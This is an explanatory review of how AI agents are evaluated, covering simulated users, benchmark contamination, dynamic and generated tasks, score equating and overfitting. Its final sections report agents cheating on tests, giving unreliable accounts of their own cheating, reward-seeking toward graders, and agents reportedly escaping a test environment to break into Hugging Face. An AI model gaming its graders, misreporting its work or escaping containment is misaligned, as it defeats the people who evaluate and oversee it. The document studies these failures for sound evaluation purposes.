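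Other researchers deliberately make the simulated customer difficult. If the customer withholds information the agent needs, the agent's score can fall for reasons unrelated to its ability. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) therefore reran every conversation in which the customer had failed to convey all the necessary information. When customers kept changing the subject, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate on *τ-bench* fell from 45.5% to 39.5%, and Qwen3 235B's fell from 41.4% to 32.3%. Impatient customers hardly affected GPT-4.1 mini, whose success rate was 45.1%.

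Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, search for the kind of simulated customer that an agent handles worst. They discard conversations in which the customer changes the goal or gets the facts wrong. This safeguard matters because the simulated user had made a task-breaking error in 28% of the 872 conversations they checked from an earlier test with varied customer personalities. On tasks not used in the search, GPT-5.4's score fell in all 12 settings, by between 5.8 and 33.7 points. These results show how an agent copes with customers chosen to make it fail, but they do not estimate its success with ordinary customers, since nobody knows how common such difficult customers are.

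None of these methods can test whether a customer wants to continue at all, because the instructions supply the goal. Chen (2026) studied this in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a model the beginning of each conversation and had it write the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

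For people who eventually paid, the simulated messages were close to the real ones. Among those who did not pay, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance and 21.9% weighed up the purchase, compared with 13.5% and 40.1% of the simulated ones. Telling the model that it could lose interest made the simulated customers less keen overall, but mostly those whose real counterparts went on to buy. This is a serious defect in a test of sales agents, but it matters less when simulating someone returning a faulty kettle, who normally has a reason to finish the conversation.

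### What simulated users can support

Zhou and colleagues still defend simulated users as fast, repeatable and suitable for broad comparisons between models. A developer can run hundreds of conversations overnight, change one line of the agent's instructions and run them all again. Repeating the conversations with people after every change would be impractical.

Simulated users are faster than human participants, but more evidence is needed that they rank agents as people would. If a simulated user made every agent look 10 points better, the ranking would stay the same. But it could just as easily favour an agent that is bad at drawing out information, because that agent gains most from a customer who volunteers it. Neither of the two studies with human participants can show whether this happens, since each tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment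 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the ranking of five simulated users stayed largely the same. That supports the index as a measure of simulated users, but is little evidence that simulated users rank agents correctly.

Using several simulated users, each run by a different model, is an easy precaution. If one agent beats another with all of them, the result probably doesn't depend on the quirks of one model. But the models may all be too cooperative, so the agents still need to be tested with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks that covers every domain. The developer should report whether the agents' ranking stayed the same.

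A check against human conversations can be small if the suspected error is large. With 100 independent conversations, the margin of error on a success rate is at most about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a gap of 14 points but not one of 5. Detecting a difference between dialect groups requires at least that many conversations from each group. Without human conversations, a developer can report how often the agent succeeded with a named simulated user, but not how often it will succeed with customers.

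## Do new or generated tasks prevent contamination?

Fixed public tasks can leak into training data, whether they require answers or actions. Both versions of SWE-bench did. To test models on unseen tasks, designers must keep adding new ones or keep the existing ones secret.

### Tasks newer than the model

The most direct way to prevent contamination is to use tasks that did not exist when the developer collected the training data. *LiveBench* takes questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets, and adds harder versions of tasks from older benchmarks. Its organizers add and update questions every month. Every question has an objective answer, so the test needs no model grader. The best models scored below 70% when *LiveBench* was released.

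LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. According to LLM Stats, each problem has a release date, so testers can score a model only on problems released after its training data ends.

Recently published problems can still be easy for current models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a model from late 2025, scored 91.7% on Artificial Analysis' *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard. A recently published problem may also be an old one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* that contests are likely to reuse earlier problems, whose solutions may have been online for years.

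For software agents, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, automated the search for new tasks:

1. They downloaded about 450,000 code changes linked to reported problems in Python projects. They kept changes that resolved a single problem, included tests and touched no more than 15 files, which left about 153,400.
2. A language model read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing it. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects.
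3. A program ran the tests before and after the developers' own fix, and kept a task only if the results met the same conditions as in SWE-bench.
4. Another model, trained on the human reviews behind SWE-bench Verified, labelled each task for clarity, difficulty and the fairness of its tests.

The result was 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects. The public leaderboard uses a small selection of recent tasks and flags a model's result if any of them predates the model's release. This rule is strict because training data usually end some months before release.

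The last step, in which a model labels the tasks, is weak. The model judged the fairness of tests correctly 67% of the time and clarity 79% of the time, but giving every task the more common clarity label would have scored 80%. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the description. A new task can therefore have the same faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench. In February 2026 the organizers addressed one of these faults in some tasks by telling agents the names of the functions that the tests call.

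Scores on the new tasks were much lower than on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-V3's March 2025 version solved 39.7% of Verified but only 21.3% of the tasks from March and April 2025, and all seven models in the comparison did worse on the new tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated some of the older scores. But people had checked the Verified tasks by hand and nobody had checked the new ones, so a difference in task quality could also explain the gap.

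Their comparison of two batches from the same pipeline is more informative. Four models from 2024 could not have seen either the January 2025 batch or the one from March and April. All four scored 0.5 to 3.0 points higher on the later batch, so it was apparently no harder. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, scored lower on the later batch, at 26.7% compared with 31.1%. Contamination of the older batch would produce this pattern, but chance could also produce it because each batch has only about a hundred tasks.

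Small batches generally make scores on dated tests imprecise. On the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard for February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3% of 57 tasks, 0.9 points ahead of GPT-5.2, a difference of about half a task. The leaderboard gives Opus a standard error of 0.66 points, but this covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. As an estimate of success on similar tasks, 65.3% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The organizers later moved to larger, less frequent batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) describes one with 110 tasks from March, April and part of May, which reduces the margin to about 9 points. However, the oldest tasks in a batch collected over several months are no longer very new.

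By June the team had published 860 leaderboard tasks with ready-made environments (Andriushchenko, 2026). Outsiders can inspect and rerun the published tasks, but developers can also train the next generation of models on them.

New tasks may also cover a skill unevenly. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) argues that dynamic benchmarks do not guarantee systematic coverage. For example, if few of last month's bug reports involved databases, tasks built from them would barely test database skills.

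*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) avoids questions and answer keys altogether by measuring how well models predict newly published text. A model that gives each next token a higher probability can compress the text into fewer bits:

$$\text{bits} = -\sum_i \log_2 P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

This test is easy to renew because it can use any new text. Earlier research cited in the paper found that models that compress text better also tend to score higher on knowledge, programming and mathematics tests. However, the method is meant for base models, which have learned only to continue text, and predicting text well is at best indirect evidence that an agent can repair a program.

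### Questions nobody can answer yet

*Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) describes the tasks in dynamic benchmarks as "guaranteed to be absent from training data". This guarantee is strongest for questions about the future, because no answer exists when the model responds. ForecastBench adds such questions every day from sources that include prediction markets, where people bet on events. FutureX is another regularly updated test of this kind.

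A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by March. It scores 0.04 if the bank cuts rates by then and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way.

One question is therefore very weak evidence of forecasting skill. A forecaster whose 80% forecasts come true exactly 80% of the time still has an average Brier score of 0.16 on those forecasts, and can easily lose to a worse forecaster over a few dozen questions. Many questions also depend on the same event, such as an election, so a hundred of them may provide much less information than a hundred separate programming tasks.

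A tester who uses forecasting questions has to wait for the outcomes, and by then newer models may be out. The old questions aren't a fair test of those models, because their training data may include the outcomes. An agent with web access can also copy the odds from a prediction market, which doesn't show that it can make a good forecast itself.

### Tasks generated by rules

A program can produce new tasks at any time. GSM-Symbolic turns school arithmetic problems into templates and fills the blanks at random. A template might read: "Someone buys x boxes of y pencils, then z more pencils. How many pencils are there?" The program also computes the answer, xy + z, so a correct template always produces correct answers. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* cites the GSM-Symbolic research as evidence that changing only the numbers can lower a model's score.

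DyVal also randomizes the structure of the problem. It generates a graph in which some points hold values and others combine them, then converts the graph into sentences. The model being tested must work out the value at the final point. For instance, if a is 3, b is 5, c is the sum of a and b, and d is c times a, then the answer is d, which is 24. Adding points and connections makes the problem harder.

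A generator's protection depends on its variety. Suppose it can produce $d$ equally likely tasks, and a model's training data contain $m$ random draws from it. The chance that all $m$ draws missed a particular task is $(1-1/d)^m$, which is close to $e^{-m/d}$. The share of a new test that the model has already seen is therefore about

$$c = 1 - e^{-m/d}$$

If a generator can produce $d$ = 1,000,000 equally likely tasks and a model has seen $m$ = 100,000 random draws, it has seen about 9.5% of the possible tasks. After a million draws the share is 63%, because some tasks come up more than once. If the model solves 60% of tasks unaided and 95% of those it has seen, 9.5% exposure raises its score by 0.095 × 35, or about 3.3 percentage points.

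The pencil template is less varied than it seems. If x, y and z each run from 2 to 50, there are 49³ = 117,649 combinations, and 100,000 draws would cover about 57% of a new test. Adding a hundred possible names for the buyer multiplies the number of texts by a hundred, but the old answers still apply because the arithmetic is the same. $d$ should therefore count only tasks with different solutions. The formula also assumes that all tasks are equally likely. If a generator favours some, the overlap is larger, at least when $m$ is no greater than $d$.

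A model can also learn the template without having seen the instance. After enough pencil problems, it needs only to multiply the first two numbers and add the third. Its score could then be far above what it would manage on arithmetic in an unfamiliar form, even if the seen share $c$ is zero. Chen and colleagues call this "in-distribution contamination". Whether it matters depends on what the score is meant to show. A model trained on DyVal graphs may be able to solve new DyVal graphs, but its score is then poor evidence of reasoning in general.

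*MACEval* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks during the test and raises the difficulty until the model fails, so the test has no fixed ceiling. The score is the sum of the model's accuracy at each level, so a model that answers everything correctly at the first level, 70% at the second and nothing at the third gets 1.7. On one arithmetic task, GPT-4o scored 1.7 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 7.2. Each level has only ten questions, so an unlucky run can end a test early. Higher levels also usually present a larger version of the same problem, such as a longer string, so the score measures how large a problem of one kind the model can handle.

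### Old questions in new words

Many good questions don't come from templates, but a language model can rewrite them. One method, ITD, uses a contamination detector to find items that a model has probably seen, then has another model rewrite them at the same difficulty. Auto-Dataset produces two kinds of new question, one that keeps the style and essential knowledge of the original and one that tests related knowledge in a different way.

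Rewording a task may not help. Chen and colleagues give the example of a request for a Python function that checks whether a number is prime. Adding "You are a helpful code assistant for Python" before the request keeps a search for exact copies from finding it, but a memorized function still solves the task. Changing the answer is a stronger defence, although in Kim and colleagues' interviews, the contaminated models kept an advantage even when letters replaced the numbers.

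The more a rewrite changes, the more likely it is to introduce a mistake. LatestEval uses a model to write reading questions about new articles, and human reviewers found that about 10% of its items were unfaithful to the source or could not be answered. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) also warn in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that rephrasing tends to make a benchmark easier and less useful. A model may therefore score lower on a rewritten benchmark because it can no longer rely on memorized answers or because the questions are flawed, and it may score higher because the questions are easier.

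### Collecting what current models get wrong

On Dynabench, a platform from 2021, people try to write examples that the current model gets wrong. For a model that classifies film reviews, someone might write "This could have been a wonderful film." If the model labels the review positive, the platform adds the example to its dataset. Developers then train a better model, and people look for its mistakes.

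A collection of questions written to fool a particular model is new and difficult, but it is unfair to that model. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of ordinary questions, and half of their failures are the same. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first scores 0% and the second 50%, although they are equally good.

Repeated rounds are also supposed to lead to better models. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked how far this process can go. In their model, developers in round $t$ train a classifier $h_t$ on the current data $\mathcal{D}_t$. People then find the cases $\overline{\mathcal{D}}_t$ on which it fails, and the organizers mix these with the original data and all the earlier failures:

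$$\mathcal{D}_{t+1} = \text{mix}\left(\mathcal{D}_0, \overline{\mathcal{D}}_0, \overline{\mathcal{D}}_1, \ldots, \overline{\mathcal{D}}_t\right)$$

They assume that a perfect classifier exists and that developers can always reduce the error on the current data to some small $\varepsilon$, but not to zero. The final answer is a majority vote of the classifiers.

Three rounds are enough for a large improvement. If the original data represent all the cases of interest, the first classifier fails on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of them. Half of the second classifier's training data consists of those failures. Its error on the whole mixture is at most $\varepsilon$, so it fails on at most $2\varepsilon$ of that half, and both classifiers fail together on at most $\varepsilon \times 2\varepsilon = 2\varepsilon^2$ of all cases. The same reasoning gives at most $3\varepsilon^2$ for the first and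 third classifiers and $6\varepsilon^2$ for the second and third. The majority is wrong only when at least two of the three fail, so

$$\text{error of the vote} \le 2\varepsilon^2 + 3\varepsilon^2 + 6\varepsilon^2 = 11\varepsilon^2$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the vote's error is at most 0.11%.

More rounds do not improve this guarantee beyond a constant factor. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds and any weights in the mixture or the vote, there are cases in which the error stays at or above $\varepsilon^2/8$. As failures accumulate, each one makes up a smaller part of the data, and later classifiers can forget what earlier ones learned. The proof does not show that such cases are common, so Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process on a set of photographs and a set of sentence pairs. In both, the error levelled off above zero even though a perfect solution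 was available.

Unclear questions make this problem worse. Suppose 4% of cases have random yes-or-no labels because annotators disagree. Any classifier will be wrong on about half of these, or 2% of all cases. If it also makes real mistakes on another 1% of all cases, two-thirds of the "failures" that people collect are noise. Shirali and colleagues prove that when the noisy share is larger than $\varepsilon$, these cases can eventually make up a substantial part of the data.

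They also found a design that reduces the guaranteed error to order $\varepsilon^3$ but requires nine rounds of data collection. It runs the three-round process three times, each time adding the failures of the earlier combined classifiers, and combines the results by vote.

The theorems concern whether the process leads to better classifiers, assuming that developers train on the collected cases. They do not cover how accurately the cases measure a language model that was not trained on them. They are a reason not to expect steady progress from simply adding rounds, which agrees with earlier experiments in which data of this kind did not reliably make models better or more robust.

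### Keeping tasks private

A benchmark can also keep its questions, or only its answers, out of public view. SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 problems in public, commercial and held-out sets, according to Codesota's *SWE-bench* page. SWE-bench's developers score its multimodal version on a private set. The original GLUE language test published its questions but kept the answers private, so researchers had to submit their models' responses for scoring.

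New tasks prevent contamination only while they stay private. To test a commercial model, the organizers usually have to send the questions to the company's servers and rely on the company not to keep them for training. Even if the company keeps nothing, its developers can overfit to the test by adjusting the model in response to repeated scores. FrontierMath used unpublished mathematics problems to prevent contamination, but *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* notes that such a fixed set may still enter training data over time.

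Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that private tasks are also harder for outsiders to check. Some benchmarks instead publish their tasks with a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers filter the tasks out of training data. This prevents accidental contamination but does not stop a developer who wants to cheat.

As a compromise, Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing the questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. When a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, that it uses to write its reply. The organizers would release these numbers, plus one further internal state, in place of the text, which ordinary training needs. Other developers would translate the numbers into their own models' internal format.

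The proposal is still far from a working benchmark. The translation would have to be accurate enough not to lower scores, and its errors might affect some models more than others. The text may also be easy to recover, because a model that can answer a question from the stored numbers can probably repeat the question when asked.

### Six criteria for a dynamic benchmark

Chen and colleagues propose six criteria for judging methods that produce new versions of a test. In the table, $\mathcal{D}$ is the original dataset and $\mathcal{D}_i$ and $\mathcal{D}_j$ are two new versions.

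| Criterion | Question | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Are the new answers right? | Average agreement with a trusted source of answers |
| Scalability | How many tasks does the money or effort buy? | Size of $\mathcal{D}_i$ / (size of $\mathcal{D}$ × cost) |
| Collision | How much do two versions overlap? | Size of $\mathcal{D}_i \cap \mathcal{D}_j$ / size of $\mathcal{D}$ |
| Stability of complexity | Are the versions equally hard? | Variance of a complexity score across versions |
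| Diversity | How different are the versions from the original and from each other? | Average difference, for example in wording |
| Interpretability | Can people follow how a method made a task? | No formula |

In their ratings of existing benchmarks, each approach has typical gaps. They give LiveBench and LiveCodeBench no credit for controlling collisions, complexity or diversity, because the organizers use whatever new material appears. Rule-based generators score better on those three criteria. No method that relies mainly on a language model gets credit for interpretability.

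The collision measure can understate the risk of contamination. Two tests of 1,000 tasks each, drawn from a generator with a million possible tasks, will share one task on average, an overlap of 0.1%. But a developer can run the generator 100,000 times to get training data, which would cover about 9.5% of the possible tasks. A second measure, the number of test versions needed to reproduce every task in an existing version, reflects this risk better.

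The stability measure also compares the new versions only with each other, not with the original. If all of them are equally hard but much harder than the original, the variance is zero, and a drop in score from the original could still come from the added difficulty. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complexity is difficult to measure outside narrow fields such as graph problems.

### Comparing scores when the tasks change

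If a model scores 60% on last year's tasks and its successor scores 56% on this year's, the successor may be worse or the tasks may be harder. Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes between benchmarks that rank models the same way after a change and benchmarks that keep the same score level. New tasks can preserve the ranking and still make scores from different years incomparable.

The table shows how large the effect can be on SWE-rebench, with results for the same models on the January and February 2026 tasks. The January figures come from the leaderboard's notes, AI-Radar (2026), and Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* (2026).

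| Model | January (48 tasks) | February (57 tasks) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 60.0% | +12.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.3% | 58.7% | +17.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |
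| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |

Scores rose by an average of 15.7 points in one month, which can't be due to better models. The tasks were new, but the organizers had also removed a limit of 80 steps, dropped the worked demonstrations from the prompt and added the function names for some tasks. Claude Code, which uses its own scaffold and was probably unaffected by the changes to the step limit and demonstrations, rose by only 5.5 points. That suggests the settings mattered more than the tasks, though the evidence is weak because each batch had only about 50 tasks. The ranking also changed, with GLM-5 moving from 5 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 in January to almost 3 points ahead in February.

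Makers of school and university exams deal with this problem by equating, which means putting scores from different versions on a common scale. A usual way is to include the same anchor tasks in both versions. Suppose last year's model A and this year's model B had these results:

| | Anchor tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, last year's test | 50% | 60% |
| Model B, this year's test | 58% | 56% |

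B did 8 points better on the anchors. If it has the same lead on the other tasks, B would have scored about 68% on last year's. It scored 56% on this year's, so the new tasks are about 12 points harder. If another new model, C, scores 61% on this year's tasks, its equated score is 61 + 12, or about 73%.

Adding a fixed number of points fails near the ends of the scale, where a model with 95% would get 107%. Testers can avoid this by working with the odds of success. In the Rasch model, a standard tool in exam design,

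$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b$$

where $P$ is the chance of success, $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the task's difficulty. Treating each test as if all its tasks were equally hard, the difference between 68% and 56% is 0.51 on this scale. Adding 0.51 turns C's 61% into 72% and the other model's 95% into 97%.

Equating brings back some of the problems that new tasks were meant to solve. The anchors are a fixed set, so they have to stay private. If B scored 58% only because it had seen them, the new tasks would look harder than they are, and equating would raise every model's score on the new test too much. There also have to be many anchors, and they have to resemble the rest of the test. With 50 of them, an 8-point lead could easily be luck, and that error would carry over to every equated score.

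The alternative is to run the same older models, called anchor models, on both versions, as in the SWE-rebench table. The nine models there gained an average of 15.7 points from January to February. GPT-5.4 entered the leaderboard with 62.8% on the February tasks, and subtracting that gain gives about 47% on January's scale, slightly below GPT-5.2's 51.0%. GPT-5.2 also did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on the February tasks. The 47% is a rough estimate because the nine models' gains ranged from 12.9 to 20.7 points, but it is a fairer comparison than the raw scores, which make GPT-5.4 look much better than January's best result of 52.9%. This method doesn't require secret tasks, but the anchor models must not have been trained on either batch, and their providers have to keep the same versions available.

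## Can agents overfit or exploit an interactive test?

Memorized answers don't help with new tasks, but an agent can still learn patterns that hold only in one environment. In a simulated shop, for example, the right product might usually be near the top of the list. An agent that relies on this pattern has overfitted to the environment. An agent may also satisfy the grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking or cheating. Xuan and colleagues list overfitting, gaming and leakage among the old problems that return when tests judge whole trajectories.

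### Lessons from video games

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured this kind of overfitting in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They built CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so there is no shortage of new ones. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and then tested them on unseen levels:

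$$\text{generalization gap} = \text{success on training levels} - \text{success on new levels}$$

The gap was large for agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. In 2020, Procgen extended the experiment to 16 games. In some of them, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

Most agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks than that; the retail part of *τ-bench* has 115. Language models start with broad knowledge that the game-playing agents lacked, so they may need fewer examples. But a developer who trains an agent on a hundred tasks has little reason to assume that it learned only the intended skill.

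Testing on unseen levels does not expose every regularity an agent might exploit either. CoinRun's coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent can do well on new levels just by running right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which an agent had learned to do this. The fault becomes visible only when somebody moves the coin. Tasks generated from a single template have the same weakness.

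### Language agents in unfamiliar environments

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama 3.1 8B in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. The environments included ALFWorld (household chores described in text), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target).

| Further training in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
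|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 34.4% | 12.5% |
| ALFWorld | 73.0% | 15.2% | 14.0% |
| WebShop | 10.8% | 58.0% | 12.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.5% | 15.0% | 48.5% |

Training the agent on household chores in ALFWorld nearly tripled its success rate there but cut its success rate on shopping tasks by more than half. Anyone who saw only the ALFWorld score would have concluded that the agent had become much better.

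The drop in WebShop success doesn't show that the household skill is fake. The model had almost no success in WebShop until Liu and colleagues trained it there briefly, so it may have just forgotten what it had recently learned. A second series of experiments, which started from a model that had also learned from expert demonstrations, provides better evidence. It included SciWorld, where agents handle objects much as they do in ALFWorld, but in a laboratory instead of a household. Training in ALFWorld raised success there from 21.9% to 82.5%, while success in SciWorld fell from 18.0% to 10.0%. If the model had mainly learned a general skill of finding and handling objects, its success in SciWorld should have risen. The comparison is imperfect, though, because SciWorld is harder and its tasks have more stages.

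Liu and colleagues improved the training by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions in about half of the attempts. After ALFWorld training with these details, success in WebShop was 23.8% instead of 15.2%, and the gain on household tasks was just as large. Success in Sokoban dropped from 14.0% to 11.2%.

Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved success in other environments better overall than training on household chores did, so realism did not protect against the losses. Liu and colleagues describe their evidence on what makes a good training environment as indicative, which seems right given that it comes from four environments and one small model from 2024.

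### A larger choice of tools

An agent can also lose tasks it used to solve when nobody has retrained it. Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarnessBench*, studied what happens when developers add to an agent's scaffold. They took 802 existing tasks and released the tools, written procedures ("skills") or specialist helper agents in three to six stages, starting with the most commonly needed. Each task enters at the first stage where everything it requires is available:

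$$t_i = \max_{c \,\in\, C_i} r(c)$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of capabilities that task $i$ requires and $r(c)$ is the stage at which capability $c$ appears. A task that needs one tool from stage 1 and another from stage 3 enters at stage 3. The agent then gets the same task again at stages 4 and 5, with more tools to choose from and no memory of earlier attempts.

Performance on earlier tasks fell by 12.1% with more tools, 13.8% with more skills and 46.4% with more helper agents. The last figure is uncertain because the project page for Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* lists the largest loss as 34.7%, also for helper agents. Success with helper agents was low to begin with (between 4% and 9% with all of them available), so a few tasks may account for the large relative loss.

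More tools also helped in one of the two task collections, where agents with the full catalogue passed 30.2% of tasks, compared with 26.0% when they had only the tools marked as necessary for each task. However, they used almost three times as much text with the full catalogue. The two results are compatible because one compares the full catalogue with a minimal set, while the other follows the same tasks as the catalogue grows. A test with a dozen hand-picked tools may be a poor guide to how agents perform in a product with hundreds.

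Ke and colleagues also let some agents learn from practice tasks between stages. On the other collection, two of these learning methods improved performance on old tasks but reduced it on newly introduced ones by 28.5% and 11.1%. Ke and colleagues suspect that the agents specialized too much in the tasks they practised on, which would be overfitting without any change to the model itself.

### How often agents cheat

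In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests 20 models on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. The third criterion makes the definition broad enough to include an agent that finishes a chore by damaging someone else's work, whether or not this improves any score.

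The table combines Gray Swan's and Faisal's figures with those for the Claude and Grok models in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating, average of 25 scenarios |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
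| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates among Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Small differences at the top mean little, since a difference of 0.8 percentage points is one run in 125. A model could also average about 63% in very different ways, either by cheating in most runs of every scenario or by cheating every time in 16 scenarios and almost never in the other nine. Nobody has shown that the 25 scenarios are typical of the work people give to agents, so 62.8% isn't an estimate of how often Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats in office work.

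*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating more narrowly, as going outside a task's scope or breaking its explicit rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. A model reads each trajectory and flags suspicious actions. AISI refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against human-identified cases, but it may still miss some cheating, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. All five models attempted to cheat on AISI's cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating.

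Asking models afterwards whether they had cheated was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently admit it. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

AISI counts attempts, many of which fail. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how much successful cheating adds to a score, using 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5%, and 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Without those passes, the rate is

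$$0.415 \times (1 - 0.371) = 0.261$$

or 26.1%. An earlier review by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, had found far less. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks it confirmed five improper passes by o4-mini and two by o3, although unsuccessful attempts were much more common. CAISI looked at models from 2025 and at different tasks, so the two results don't show by themselves that cheating has increased. They do show that a rate from one test can't be carried over to another.

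Some attempts have had consequences outside the test. AISI once set a task that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying until it triggered a security alert in the institute's own systems, though it did no damage. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

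### Answers on the open web

BrowseComp uses 1,266 questions to test whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. Some of the answers have leaked onto web pages that an agent may find while searching. CAISI distinguishes finding leaked answers this way from training-data contamination, because it can happen even when the tasks are newer than the model.

In March 2026 Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp results after improving its detection of unintended solutions. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports 11 such solutions in the multi-agent version of the test. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions. Opus still answered eight of the 11 correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic made the same kind of correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also had 11 flagged solutions. Sonnet answered only five correctly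 on the rerun, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

The corrections are too small to affect most comparisons. The reruns show that an agent that finds a leaked answer may also be able to answer the question properly, so counting every flagged solution as a failure understates what the model can do. The same applies to Kouremetis' 26.1%, where every pass that involved cheating is counted as a task the model could not solve. Undetected cheating would have the opposite effect on that figure.

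Anthropic linked the BrowseComp corrections to a separate account of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The main danger for a search benchmark is that a model that recognizes the test may look for the test's answers instead of the facts. Recognition can affect everything a model does in a test of conduct.

### Learning to please the grader

A model that does what its grader wants and a model that does what its developer wants behave identically as long as the two agree. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them in July 2026:

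1. They generated two collections of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one, the automated grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each collection.
3. They gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

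They applied this to two stages of the training run behind OpenAI's o3, in versions without safety training.

| Share of attempts in which the model broke its promise | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference in points | 16 | 78 |

The early model's behaviour depended only slightly on what it had read about the grader. The late model's behaviour depended on it heavily, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the opposite of what the grader valued each time. The late model had broken the promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading the others, so the large change came from the documents that said the grader valued honesty.

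They ran a similar experiment with harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. For these they compared the odds instead of the percentages, so that a habit which was already nearly universal would not hide an effect:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

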